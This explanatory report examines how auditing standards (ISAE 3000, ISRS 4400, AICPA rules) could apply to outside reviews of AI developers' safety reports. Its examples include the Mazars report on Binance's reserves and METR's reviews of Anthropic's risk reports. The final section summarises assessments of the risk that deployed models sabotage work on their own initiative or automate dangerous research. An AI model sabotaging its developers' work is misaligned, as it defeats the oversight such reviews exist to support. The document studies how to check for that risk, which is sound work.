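Reports that cite the standard do not always follow this advice. In December 2022 the accounting firm Mazars reported on the bitcoin that the cryptocurrency exchange Binance held for its customers. Mazars' *Proof of Reserve (“POR”) Report* (2022) states that the work is not an assurance engagement, but one of its procedures is to "conclude" whether Binance's assets cover what it owes. In another, the firm relied on management's explanation of Binance's scripts and reported that it had "ensured" they were designed to extract a complete list of customer balances. The same day, The Block's *Binance's bitcoin reserves are collateralized 101% according to Mazars report* (2022) reported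 that the firm had "concluded" that the reserves were sufficient.

### Rewriting a vague procedure

Suppose a developer proposes the procedure "Review whether incidents were handled reasonably." The IAASB criticises a very similar one, in which the reviewer would review cost allocations and determine if they are reasonable. "Review" could suggest limited assurance. "Reasonably" could mean quickly, thoroughly or openly, and one reviewer might accept a two-day response that another would call slow. The procedure also doesn't specify which incidents it covers or which records would show how staff handled them.

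The developer and the reviewer first have to decide what good handling would look like in the records. The developer's incident policy might require an engineer to respond within 4 hours and a safety manager to approve a written analysis within 14 days. They could then agree on this:

> Inspect the engineering ticket for each of the 48 serious incidents in the log for 1 January to 30 June. List every incident with a gap of more than 4 hours between the time staff logged it and the first entry by an engineer. Check whether the ticket contains a written analysis that names a safety manager as approver and gives the date of approval. List every incident that has no approved analysis, or whose analysis was approved more than 14 days after the incident was logged.

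Two reviewers would now open the same 48 tickets and read the same times, so they should list the same late responses.

The new procedure no longer covers whether the handling was reasonable. Four hours might be far too slow for the theft of a model's weights, and a manager can approve a poor analysis. The developer's policy sets the four-hour limit and the approval requirement, so readers need to see the policy along with the findings to judge whether it is strict enough.

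### An incident that took 41 days

The developer reported that it closed 45 of the 48 incidents within 30 days. Suppose the engagement letter tells the reviewer to put those 45 in the order in which staff logged them and select every third one, starting with the first. This gives 15 incidents. For each, the reviewer traces the closing date in the log to the engineering ticket, which shows when the repair went live. The finding might be:

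> For 14 of the 15 incidents, the closing date in the log matched the date on the ticket. For incident 19, which staff logged on 3 March, the closing date is 31 March in the log (28 days) and 13 April on the ticket (41 days). Management told us that the log shows the date of a temporary fix.

The reviewer does not say whether one error in 15 is minor or worrying. The Australian standard-setter AUASB explains in an older version of its standard that the reviewer in this kind of engagement does not assess materiality when deciding what evidence to gather. So the reviewer cannot leave out the late incident on the grounds that it makes little difference to the total.

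A reviewer giving limited assurance could find the same error and leave it out of the report. The developer closed at most 44 incidents on time, or about 92%, rather than the reported 94%. The rate could be lower, because the reviewer has not traced the other 30 dates. One error in 15 would mean about three in 45 at the same rate, which would leave 42 incidents closed on time, or about 88%. But 15 is too small a sample for a reliable estimate, so the reviewer would probably want to check more tickets.

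If all the other dates proved correct, the true figure would be 44, and the developer might correct its statement. If it did not, the reviewer could still treat the difference of one incident as immaterial, give a clean conclusion in the negative form, and leave incident 19 out of its report. The reader would then have a professional's conclusion on the whole figure but would not know about the error. With agreed-upon procedures, the reader learns about the error but has to judge how much it matters.

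An agreed-upon procedures report can also leave out small errors if the parties set a threshold in advance. In one of the IAASB's sample reports, the reviewer lists a payment as an exception only if it differs from the contract by more than $100. The two dates for incident 19 are 13 days apart. If the developer had asked the reviewer to list only differences of more than 14 days, the report would have shown no exceptions.

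The description of the procedure must state the threshold, so a careful reader could notice it but would not know what differences had gone unreported because of it. In the Binance engagement, Mazars compared the exchange's own balances with those on the blockchains and found no difference greater than 1%. Binance reported holding about 582,000 bitcoin, so differences adding up to about 5,800 bitcoin could have gone unreported.

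### Can a company choose flattering procedures?

The main objection to agreed-upon procedures is that the developer helps to choose them. It usually knows where its records are weak and can propose procedures that avoid those weaknesses. For example, if it suspects that staff left incidents out of the log, it can propose only procedures that start from the log. The reviewer could then perform every procedure honestly, report only true findings and still miss the unlogged incidents.

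The 2023 *Investor Advisory* from staff at the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, makes a similar point about cryptocurrency companies, calling reports like the one on Binance "inherently limited". According to Accounting Today's coverage of the warning, the company's executives decide on the procedures, and the report contains no claim that those procedures are sufficient.

ISRS 4400 partly addresses the problem in paragraph 21, under which a reviewer must not accept or continue an engagement if aware of facts indicating that the procedures are inappropriate for its purpose. The guidance in paragraph A28 gives the example of procedures "selected in a manner intended to bias the intended users' decision-making". Other warning signs are unreliable subject matter and users who would be better served by an assurance engagement. If the head of safety mentioned gaps in the log and the developer then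 removed the search for unlogged incidents from the procedures, the reviewer would have a strong reason to refuse.

This duty depends on what the reviewer knows. The reviewer has to understand the purpose of the engagement, but does not have to study the developer's systems for weak points as it would for assurance. A reviewer that knows little about incident logs may see nothing wrong with a list of procedures that would make the developer look good. If the reviewer does refuse, the developer could take the same list to another firm, and the public would probably never hear about the refusal.

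Under the standard, outside users can join the engaging party in agreeing on the procedures, and the reviewer may ask the developer to show these users the list or get their acknowledgment of it. A cloud provider or a government agency that buys AI services could insist on a search for unlogged incidents. But the standard does not require anyone to consult users, and the general public cannot negotiate an engagement letter. Even expert outsiders may not know which of the developer's systems would hold traces of an unlogged incident.

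A common list of procedures would make it harder for each company to tailor its own. A reviewer can already compare proposed procedures with written requirements in a law or contract. If the companies in the White House accord included a list of procedures in their minimum standards, the reviewer could compare against that too. The companies would still write the list themselves, unless regulators or customers took part.

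The report must also describe every procedure, so readers can look for gaps. Someone who understands incident logs would notice that every check began from the log. In the Binance report, for example, Mazars found that Binance's assets covered 97% of what it owed customers on one measure and 101% on another, which left out bitcoin that Binance had lent to customers who had pledged other assets as security. Because the report gives both figures, readers can decide which measure they trust. They can also see that the work covered only bitcoin and tokens that represent it, at a single moment.

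Readers benefit from the list only if they get the whole report. If the reviewer adds a summary, it must include a warning that reading it is not a substitute for reading the complete report. But the standard does not bind the developer's press office, which could announce that an outside firm found no exceptions without mentioning the threshold.

The published list may also omit procedures that the parties dropped. Under the standard, procedures can change as new information comes to light. The reviewer may report which ones changed and why, but usually does not have to. So a developer could ask to replace a procedure after an awkward early result. The reviewer would have to consider whether this was meant to mislead, but readers might never learn about the change.

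A developer that knows the reviewer will take every third incident, starting with the first, can tidy up those 15 tickets beforehand. The reviewer could avoid this by choosing the starting point at random on the day and recording it in the report. Publishing the full list of procedures before the work begins, and explaining any later changes, would make it harder to quietly drop an awkward procedure.

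### Independence

ISRS 4400 does not itself require the reviewer to be independent of the company, and the accountants' international ethics code has no independence rules for agreed-upon procedures. Unless a law, a contract or another rule adds some, the reviewer states in the report that there were no independence requirements to comply with, as Mazars did for Binance. The reviewer must still be objective, meaning it must not let bias, conflicts of interest or undue influence compromise its judgment.

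The body that oversees the IAASB in the public interest wanted reviewers to disclose whether they are in fact independent. The board's staff replied that, without independence rules for this work, a reviewer has no standard for judging whether it is independent, and that saying either way could confuse readers. This is logical, but it doesn't help readers much, because the required sentence could come from a reviewer with no other ties to the developer or from one that earns a large part of its income from the developer.

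The independence rule can arguably be lighter for agreed-upon procedures, because bias has less room to affect findings, which are facts that another reviewer could reproduce, than an opinion. But bias can still affect the choice of procedures, and a reviewer that wants to keep a client may not press for an inconvenient one. The developer and the reviewer can address this by agreeing to specific independence requirements in the engagement letter. The report must then name them and state that the reviewer complied. The IAASB suggests agreeing to such requirements when the reviewer also audits the company's financial statements, because readers may assume that the reviewer is independent for both jobs.

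American rules on independence are stricter. They treat an agreed-upon procedures engagement as attestation work, and CAMICO, which insures accounting firms, reminds firms that they must be independent to perform it.

### Who may receive the report

The American standard for these engagements is AT-C section 215. Until recently, it required every named user to agree to the procedures and take responsibility for whether they were sufficient, and the accountant had to restrict the report to those users. The PCAOB's *AT Section 201* follows this older model. The model makes it harder for a developer to choose only procedures that will make it look good, because each intended reader must accept them. But a developer could not use this model for a public report, because all members of the public could never agree to the procedures.

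In 2019, the AICPA changed the rules for reports dated on or after 15 July 2021. Only the engaging party now has to acknowledge that the procedures are appropriate, and the accountant can choose whether to restrict the report, according to EY's *AICPA allows agreed-upon procedures engagements to be performed in more situations* (2019). One of EY's examples is a large company that wants to show all its employees its progress on diversity hiring goals. A developer could publish findings about its incident log in the same way.

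The revision opened these reports to the public and removed the guarantee that their readers had agreed to the procedures. In return, the accountant has to warn readers that the procedures may not cover everything that interests them, and that each reader is responsible for deciding whether the procedures are appropriate for their purposes.

The AICPA's *SSAE No. 19, Agreed-Upon Procedures Engagements* (2023) explains that the revised rules also let the parties develop procedures during the engagement, with the accountant's help. An accountant who finds a second source of incident data in the third week can suggest comparing it with the log. A developer could also use this flexibility to replace an awkward procedure.

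The international standard also used to restrict reports to the parties that had agreed to the procedures. The IAASB dropped that rule because people outside the contract often needed the reports. Where the law allows, the reviewer may still restrict a report if outsiders are likely to misunderstand it or it contains confidential information. Both conditions could apply to a report on security incidents. A developer might then share the full report with regulators and large customers, and the public would see only what the developer chose to say about it.

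Parties may also use agreed-upon procedures where their contract calls for something that sounds stronger. The Center for Audit Quality (2022), which represents American audit firms, notes that a contract may require an "audit" of information one party gives the other, and the two may agree that agreed-upon procedures are enough. The party relying on the information can object if it wants more.

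## Which statements in a safety report can support a conclusion

A developer that wants a conclusion instead of a list of findings has to make a statement that a reviewer can measure against criteria. Some statements in safety reports are too vague to measure, and others concern things that nobody can check yet. ISAE 3000 sets preconditions for every assurance engagement, so the reviewer has to address these problems before accepting the work.

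### The preconditions for an assurance engagement

The IAASB lists the preconditions in paragraph 24. A few are easy to meet, such as putting the conclusion in a written report. For an AI safety report, the difficult ones concern the subject matter, the criteria, the evidence and the purpose of the engagement.

The subject matter must be identifiable, and people must be able to measure or evaluate it consistently. A claim of "a strong safety culture" would probably not meet this requirement, because two observers could visit the same office and disagree. The developer could instead report that 68% of employees who answered a survey felt able to raise a safety concern. A reviewer could check that figure against the survey responses, although a high percentage would not prove that the culture is strong.

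Suitable criteria have five characteristics. The last column of the table gives a rule for counting incidents that would lack each one.

| Characteristic | Requirement | Unsuitable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The resulting information helps intended users make decisions | Count every closed ticket, including password resets |
| Completeness | The information omits nothing that could reasonably affect those decisions | Leave out incidents that outsiders discovered |
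| Reliability | Different reviewers get reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances | Treat an incident as serious if the engineer on duty thinks it is |
| Neutrality | The information is free from bias | Stop the 30-day clock whenever the developer considers an incident complex |
| Understandability | Intended users can understand the information | Rank incidents by internal codes without explaining them |

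Users also need access to the criteria. The developer can publish them separately or include them in its safety report, or the reviewer can include them in its own report. Some criteria, such as how to measure time in hours and minutes, need no explanation.

The IAASB states in paragraph A10 that criteria unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance. A developer with vague criteria therefore cannot turn to limited assurance, even though it requires less work from the reviewer. If nobody has defined a serious incident, the reviewer cannot tell what would count as an error at either level. The negative wording of a limited assurance conclusion would make the problem worse, because a reviewer could truthfully report that it noticed nothing wrong with a statement that has no clear meaning.

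The reviewer must also expect to get enough evidence. If a developer deletes internal messages after 90 days, a reviewer who arrives in July may find little evidence of how staff handled an incident in January. A shortage of evidence for a positive opinion does not justify switching to limited assurance. The developer needs a reasonable basis for its statement before the reviewer arrives, and cannot rely on the review in place of its own checks.

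Finally, the engagement needs a rational purpose. The reviewer considers who chose the criteria, how much room those criteria leave for bias, what the developer has excluded from the review and why, and whether the developer wants to use the reviewer's name inappropriately. For example, a developer might request assurance only on attendance at safety training, then print the reviewer's name on the cover of a report about catastrophic risk. The reviewer would have good reason to refuse the engagement even if the attendance figure met all the other preconditions.

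If a precondition is missing and the developer cannot fix the problem, the reviewer must decline the assurance engagement unless the law requires it. A reviewer legally required to proceed may not claim to have followed ISAE 3000. Before accepting, the reviewer may be able to limit the engagement to the aspects of the subject that have suitable criteria, but the report may then need to make clear that it does not cover the whole subject. A reviewer who discovers unsuitable criteria after accepting the work must consider withdrawing, and cannot give a clean conclusion if the engagement continues.

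### Is the report right, or is the company safe?

Suppose the developer had reported that it closed only 10 of its 48 serious incidents within 30 days. If the figure were right, a reviewer could give a clean conclusion, and readers could trust the report while still having good reason to worry about the company.

This conclusion would come from an attestation engagement, in which someone other than the reviewer, usually the developer, measures the subject against the criteria. The reviewer then concludes whether the resulting information is free from material misstatement. In a direct engagement, the reviewer does the measuring. The developer would hand over its incident records, and the reviewer would use the criteria to work out how many incidents the developer closed on time and present that result with its conclusion.

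In a direct engagement, the reviewer reports how the company performed against the criteria, while in an attestation engagement the reviewer reports whether readers can rely on the company's account. The two conclusions can be similar. If a company states that its governance structure met a published set of criteria, a reviewer who agrees with the statement also tells readers something about the governance.

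A conclusion's wording may not show whether the engagement was an attestation or a direct one. The IAASB allows an attestation conclusion to refer to the company's statement, the reported information or the underlying subject itself. "The developer complied with its incident policy, in all material respects" could therefore come from either kind of engagement, and readers need to check who measured compliance. The requirements in ISAE 3000 are written for attestation, but reviewers can adapt them for direct work. AICPA's *SSAE No. 22* (2020) mentions the separate American standards for assertion-based and direct examinations.

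Neither kind of engagement establishes that a company is safe unless the criteria define what "safe" means. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compliance reviews, which examine whether a company follows its safety framework, from adequacy reviews, which examine whether the framework and the way the company implements it are good enough to control the risks. A company could comply fully with a framework that is too weak to control the risks.

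The advantage of attestation is that the company must commit to a statement and take responsibility for it. A direct engagement may suit readers better if the company has published no usable statement or has chosen a flattering measure. The reviewer needs suitable criteria in both cases, so the wording of each claim matters. The next five examples come from an invented safety report but represent common kinds of statement.

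### A count: "We have 112 safety staff"

A reviewer can give a conclusion on a developer's reported number of safety staff once the developer defines safety staff. Suppose 80 employees work only on safety and another 64 spend half their time on it. The developer has 80 safety staff if it counts only full-time specialists, 112 if it counts full-time equivalents, and 144 if it counts everyone involved.

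The criteria also have to define which work counts as safety work. An engineer who trains a model to follow instructions more reliably could be improving safety, the product or both. If the developer classifies all such work as safety, the figure may be consistent but mislead readers who define safety more narrowly. The developer would also have to decide whether to include contractors and vacancies, and specify a date for the count.

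Payroll records can confirm who worked for the company, but half-time work is harder to check. If employees do not record their hours, the reviewer might have only managers' estimates, which it could compare with project lists and interviews. With adequate evidence, a limited assurance conclusion could be:

> Based on our procedures and the evidence we gathered, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the developer has not properly prepared, in all material respects, its statement that it had 112 full-time-equivalent safety staff on 30 June, using the definition in its appendix.

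### A process: "We sought feedback before each release"

Homewood and colleagues give an example of a framework commitment similar to this claim, to "solicit internal and external feedback on the capabilities report", which describes what a model can do. A company could meet the wording of this commitment by emailing the report to one outside academic an hour before the release and ignoring the reply.

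Suitable criteria might require the developer to send the full draft to two internal teams that did not write it and to one outside organisation at least ten working days before deciding on the release. They might also require a named executive to record a response to every comment. The reviewer could then compare the dates of the emails with the date of the release decision and read the responses.

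If the developer released only four models in the period, the reviewer could check all four. One missed consultation would probably be material, since it would affect a quarter of the releases, and it would matter more if that model were the most capable. If the reviewer found no such failure and had enough evidence for a positive opinion, it could write:

> In our opinion, the developer complied, in all material respects, with its published feedback criteria for the four models it released between 1 January and 30 June.

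This opinion would not cover the quality of the feedback or whether the developer was right to release the models.

### A control: "Our access controls protect our model weights"

A safety report's statement about controls against theft could mean that the controls exist, that they operated throughout the period, or that no thief could get past them. A reviewer could readily reach a conclusion on the first two. For the third, the reviewer would need security specialists to attack the system, and criteria that define the attacker's skill and resources.

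The IAASB gives an example of a statement that can support a conclusion, which is that a company's internal control "operated effectively in terms of XYZ criteria" during a stated period. For access to model weights, the criteria could require that a manager approves every request, the system removes departing employees' access within 24 hours, and the security team checks the full access list each month. The criteria also need a rule for deciding when failures are serious enough to make a control ineffective.

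The reviewer would need records from the whole period, because the access list in June would show little about January. The reviewer might find that a former employee kept access for nine days but never used it, in which case the control failed but the weights stayed safe. Every control could also operate as described while a spy with a valid account copied the weights.

For reasonable assurance, the opinion could be:

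> In our opinion, the developer's listed access controls operated effectively, in all material respects, from 1 January to 30 June, based on its published control criteria.

A conclusion about how controls operated during a period can still be useful after that period ends. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) judge that assurance on access controls, logging and monitoring goes out of date more slowly than assurance on a model's behaviour, because models and methods of attacking them change faster. They expect assurance on governance to last longest. These ratings are based on reasoning rather than measurement, and a June opinion on access controls would be much less useful if the company rebuilt its access system in July.

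### A judgement: "The risk of catastrophe is very low"

A reviewer could not give an assurance conclusion on a statement that the risk of catastrophe is "very low" if the report doesn't define those terms. One reader might take "very low" to mean one chance in a hundred per year, while another might take it to mean one in a million. Even readers who agreed on a number might disagree about what counts as a catastrophe.

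A definition would help, but probably not enough. Suppose the developer defines "very low" as less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model causes more than 1,000 deaths. To support this from experience alone, with 95% confidence, one would need about 30,000 years without such an event, assuming the same independent risk each year:

0.9999^30,000 ≈ 0.05

The reviewer would therefore have to rely on arguments about the model, its safeguards and the people who might misuse it. Experts could apply the same definition to the same evidence and reach very different probabilities. The criteria would not be reliable unless the developer also published a method that gave reasonably consistent answers.

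The reviewer could still give a conclusion on how the developer reached its judgement. The developer's framework might require a named committee to consider every test result on a list, obtain a written objection from an internal critic, and record its reasons. A limited assurance conclusion could then be:

> Based on our procedures and the evidence we gathered, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the developer did not follow, in all material respects, the risk assessment procedure in its framework. We give no conclusion on whether the risk is very low.

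The last sentence matters because readers could easily mistake a conclusion on the procedure for agreement with the result. An expert evaluator can also publish its own reasoned view of the risk, as METR does. That view may be more useful to readers than a conclusion on the committee's paperwork, but it is a different kind of statement from an accountant's assurance conclusion.

### A promise: "We will pause deployment if a model crosses our threshold"

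A reviewer cannot establish today whether a company will keep a promise in its safety report under commercial pressure next year. ISAE 3000 does not exclude information about the future, but the IAASB warns that the evidence for it is likely to be less objective. A reviewer can examine the assumptions behind a forecast of computing costs, but whether a company keeps a promise depends largely on what its leaders later choose to do.

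The reviewer could check whether the company has prepared to keep it. An agreed-upon procedures report might contain this finding:

> We inspected the minutes of the 12 May board meeting. They record that the board adopted the pause commitment in section 6 of the safety framework and made the chief safety officer responsible for it.

After a year, the promise becomes a claim about the past, and a reviewer may be able to give a conclusion on whether the company kept it. But if no model crossed the threshold, the company had no opportunity to break the promise. The criteria should then also cover whether the company tested every model on schedule, since a company that ran no tests would never record a crossing.

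### Can a company's own framework serve as criteria?

A developer could state that it complied with its safety framework. The framework would then serve as the benchmark, and the developer would not have to write new criteria for each sentence. ISAE 3000 allows a company to write criteria for its own circumstances, provided they do not produce misleading information, and readers can already see a published framework. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, had committed to commissioning compliance reviews, according to Homewood and colleagues. But seven months later, Gomez and colleagues saw little evidence that outside assurance yet covered compliance with safety frameworks or company-wide governance.

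Many frameworks leave the company a lot of discretion, which makes a conclusion harder to support. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%.

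The researchers also calculated that a company adopting the group's best practice on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

| Area | Median score | Score with the best practices in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards and monitoring) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

These scores measure how much of a demanding ideal each framework covers, which does not directly show whether the framework could serve as criteria. A short framework with three precise commitments could score badly and still be easy to check. The researchers acknowledge that the scoring involved judgment. It also assessed whether commitments were present rather than how good they were.

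They found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development. A company that promises only to consider a pause can comply whether or not it pauses, so readers would learn almost nothing from a clean conclusion about that promise. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable conditions.

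Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors. A reviewer checking such a commitment might need confidential information from a rival, which the company could not provide. Some companies had also weakened commitments without a clear justification when they revised their frameworks, so the reviewer's report would have to identify the version of the framework and the dates it covered.

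The governance gap is more encouraging for external reviews. The group's best practices combined would score 75%, and much non-capability safety information concerns governance. Companies can borrow established methods from other industries for matters such as committee approvals and internal audit, but methods for analysing the risks of advanced models are still developing.

### Turning vague commitments into testable definitions

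The obvious reply to these criticisms is that a company can translate its framework into testable definitions before the review. Homewood and colleagues describe three ways to assess compliance:

- grade each commitment as written, for example as compliant, partially compliant or noncompliant
- list the controls that would fulfil each commitment and check whether they are in place
- describe the processes behind each commitment and rate their maturity against a target level.

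Grading the commitments as written is cheap and easy to follow, but according to the paper, the results could be highly open to interpretation. The IAASB makes nearly the same objection to a conclusion without suitable criteria. The paper's "minimalist" option uses this method and relies on sources such as organisation charts and board minutes. It might be a useful first step for a company, but under this option many framework commitments would probably fail the preconditions for assurance on both criteria and evidence.

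Maturity ratings give more detail about how well a process works. A company might aim for the third level of its scale, "defined & managed". But reviewers would need clear descriptions of each level to rate the same process consistently. Organisations also do not commonly use these ratings to assess compliance.

A list of controls seems the best fit for assurance. Suppose the framework commits the developer to "consider pausing deployment as appropriate where risks are severe". The developer could publish this definition alongside it:

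> If a model's score on a listed test exceeds the critical threshold, the release committee will block outside access within 24 hours. It will restore access only after all six safeguards in the appendix have passed their stated tests. The committee's secretary will record the time of each step.

A reviewer could check this against test results, access logs and the committee's records. The developer should publish the definition before the period begins, because otherwise it could choose limits it already knows it has met.

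Translating a commitment into controls can also lose the commitment's purpose. In an example from Homewood and colleagues, the objective is to keep a safety case accurate after a model is deployed. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system poses acceptable risk. The five sample controls include naming two people to monitor the safety case, reviewing threats every quarter and holding a meeting after each release. The company could do all of these things and still have an inaccurate safety case, so a conclusion on the controls should not claim that the company met the objective.

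The company also has an incentive to write lenient definitions. ISAE 3000 gives some protection because it requires the reviewer to reject criteria that would mislead users. The IAASB also considers an engagement more likely to have a rational purpose if users helped choose the criteria. For an AI developer, regulators or large customers could help choose them.

Some commitments will be hard to turn into criteria that a reviewer can test, and rigid controls may not suit new risks well. The company could exclude those commitments from the assurance engagement and disclose which ones they are. Readers would then know that "complied with our framework" covered, for instance, 22 of 30 commitments, and could see what the other eight were.

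Legal penalties may push companies toward either precise or vague definitions. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. Precise definitions could help a company show that it complied, but they would also make a breach easier to prove, so its lawyers might prefer vague ones.

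### What American accountants may review

An American developer may have fewer options even if its criteria are suitable. In US attestation standards, a "review engagement" gives limited assurance and an "examination" gives reasonable assurance. GAO's *Types of GAGAS Engagements*, part of the US government auditing standards, excludes from review-level work any reporting on internal control or on compliance with laws, regulations, contracts and grant agreements. It refers to the AICPA's AT-C section 210 for review engagements.

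The restriction has a long history. Under a PCAOB paragraph that applied to audits of fiscal years beginning before June 2014, accountants were not to accept a review of a company's compliance with specified requirements or of its internal control over compliance.

The AICPA has proposed a further revision of AT-C 210. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the proposed requirements would mostly match those for reviews of financial statements. Those reviews don't require the accountant to understand a company's internal control, so the proposal gives little reason to expect that accountants will be allowed to give limited assurance on internal control. A developer should assume that the prohibition still applies and ask its accountant to check the version in force before they agree on terms.

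The bar could affect a large part of a safety report. GAO broadly describes internal control as a process that gives reasonable assurance that an organisation will achieve its objectives, and GAO's examples include safeguarding sensitive information. Controls over access to model weights would fit that description. An accountant might argue for a narrower definition, but a cautious firm would probably not rely on it.

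| Subject | Options for an American accountant |
|---|---|
| Number of incidents or safety staff | Limited assurance, reasonable assurance or agreed-upon procedures |
| Whether access controls operated effectively | Reasonable assurance or agreed-upon procedures |
| Compliance with SB 53 | Reasonable assurance or agreed-upon procedures |
| Compliance with the company's own framework | Limited assurance is uncertain, because the framework is a company policy but many of its commitments concern controls, and SB 53 attaches fines to breaches |

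The White House accord asks an outside party to assess whether controls are operating as intended. If the AICPA's ban on limited assurance over internal control applies to safety controls, an American accountant would need to give reasonable assurance to offer a conclusion on that question. The accountant could perform agreed-upon procedures instead, but the developer would then get no conclusion. A reviewer outside the accounting profession is not bound by the AICPA's standards and could offer limited assurance under ISAE 3000 if it met that standard's conditions.

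ISAE 3000 has no equivalent prohibition, so an accountant using it could give limited assurance on the same kind of controls at a European developer. Readers might then see a list of findings for the American company and a clean limited assurance conclusion for the European one, even if the two companies' controls were equally good.

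## How published reviews of AI safety reports are worded

Outside reviewers of AI safety reports have mostly written their conclusions in their own words. METR's reviews of Anthropic, which are among the most detailed, deal mainly with arguments about what models might do. But METR also had to judge surveys, redactions and company answers, many of which an accountant could have reported on.

### Three reviews of Anthropic's reports

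In October 2025, Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) as practice for obligations it might take on later. The report describes the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's deployed models as very low but not fully negligible. Sabotage here means harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic released the report with an internal review and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

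In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Two months later, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covered one section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which is more than 90 pages long.

| Review | What METR examined | Non-public material | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
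| October 2025 (about ten weeks' work) | The pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | The unredacted report, a draft internal review, sample test data, written and spoken answers, and an interview with one employee | Agrees that the risk is low |
| March 2026 (three weeks) | The sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions | Agrees that the risk is very low but not negligible, though several supporting claims are weak |
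| May 2026 (seven weeks) | The section on the risk that models automate dangerous research | An internal review, some monitoring results, the staff survey's questions, and summaries of follow-up conversations | Agrees that the risk is very low, but finds the report's evidence inadequate |

METR grades each major claim on whether the company explains its evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR itself believes the claim, using evidence from any source. METR calls an issue significant if it creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim without affecting the report's key conclusion, and critical if it makes METR significantly disagree with that conclusion. METR marked no issue as critical in any of the three reviews.

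An accountant would judge an error by whether it could change the decisions of the report's users, whereas METR rates an issue by whether it changes METR's own view of the conclusion. If METR already has good evidence from elsewhere that the conclusion is right, it may not rate even very weak evidence in the company's report as a critical issue.

The grades are hard to compare across reviews because the same grade can accompany different criticisms. METR's March 2026 review and the updated version of its May review give the main conclusion the same three grades: significant issues with the reasoning, sufficient information, and agreement. But in March METR wrote only that it would be less confident without several weeks of uneventful public use, whereas in May it thought the report failed to establish its conclusion.

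The terms also vary, both between reviews and within them. In 2026, METR renamed the grade it had called "non-critical" in 2025 to "significant issue(s)", with nearly the same definition. In October 2025, METR agreed in its summary that the risk was "low" and later in the same document that it was "very low". METR probably intended no difference, but it defined neither term.

### Statements about process

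Some of METR's sentences about process already resemble an accountant's wording.

| METR's statement | Nearest accounting form | What METR relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic made five redactions and marked each with a footnote (March 2026) | A finding | The unredacted and public versions |
| Anthropic stated that it had received no reports of breaches of its safety policy relating to sabotage (October 2025) | A finding from an inquiry ("management told us") | Anthropic's answer |
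| METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies between the company's answers and an employee's account (October 2025) | The negative form | One interview |
| The redactions strike a reasonable balance between commercial interests and transparency (October 2025) | A positive opinion, on loosely defined criteria | Both versions of the report, and METR's judgement |

The employee interview was a check on what METR calls an assurance checklist, a list of ten assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm or reject, each with a short explanation. One assumption was that nobody had withheld information that researchers would consider essential for judging the model's dangerous capabilities. METR had used a similar checklist with OpenAI in its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.

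"Assurance" here means that the company assures the reviewer. Accountants call such statements written representations. ISAE 3000 requires the reviewer to request them but does not treat them as sufficient evidence on their own. METR took a similar view and asked to interview employees who had not seen their employer's answers. Anthropic advertised internally for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other employees privately, but METR had conducted only one interview when it published. One interview is weak evidence, though METR gives the number, so readers can discount it accordingly.

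The checklist was still useful. Anthropic first answered that a certain kind of pressure on the model during training had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A company can evidently give a wrong answer on such a checklist without meaning to mislead anyone, and a reviewer who only filed the answers would not have discovered the problem.

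METR could not publish Anthropic's answers or disclose which assumptions the company had confirmed. Readers can see the questions but must rely on METR's statement that Anthropic completed the list. In an agreed-upon procedures report, the reviewer would have to give the result of each inquiry, so the company would have to let its answers be published or restrict who could read the report.

### The May 2026 review

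In the section that METR reviewed in May, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It used AI research as an early proxy for other dangerous fields and argued that the model could not easily replace even an entry-level researcher at the company. Most of its automated tests for this had become too easy for its models, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

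The key question was whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported the result in one sentence: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

METR found several problems with using the survey this way:

- The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who saw a 1% chance and one who saw a 49% chance would have ticked the same box.
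- Five employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, which might have nudged them towards lower ones.
- The survey's opening line called it a main input on "ruling out or in" a risk threshold, and the key table asked about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months.
- Sixteen responses are few, and METR's own experiments with software developers had made it doubt that people judge AI's effect on their work accurately.

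METR said it had no reason to expect that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone in the follow-up conversations, but it disclosed that it had seen only summaries of them. This is another statement close to the negative form, and the disclosure shows how far readers can rely on it.

METR also objected to the argument itself. Ruling out full automation does not rule out the danger, because AI might speed up research dramatically while people still set its direction. Anthropic had also not explained why AI research should give early warning about other fields. METR thought that claim was probably right but did not investigate it deeply, because it lacks expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. It still agreed that the risk was very low "in any domain", which is a broad conclusion for a reviewer that says it lacks expertise in some domains.

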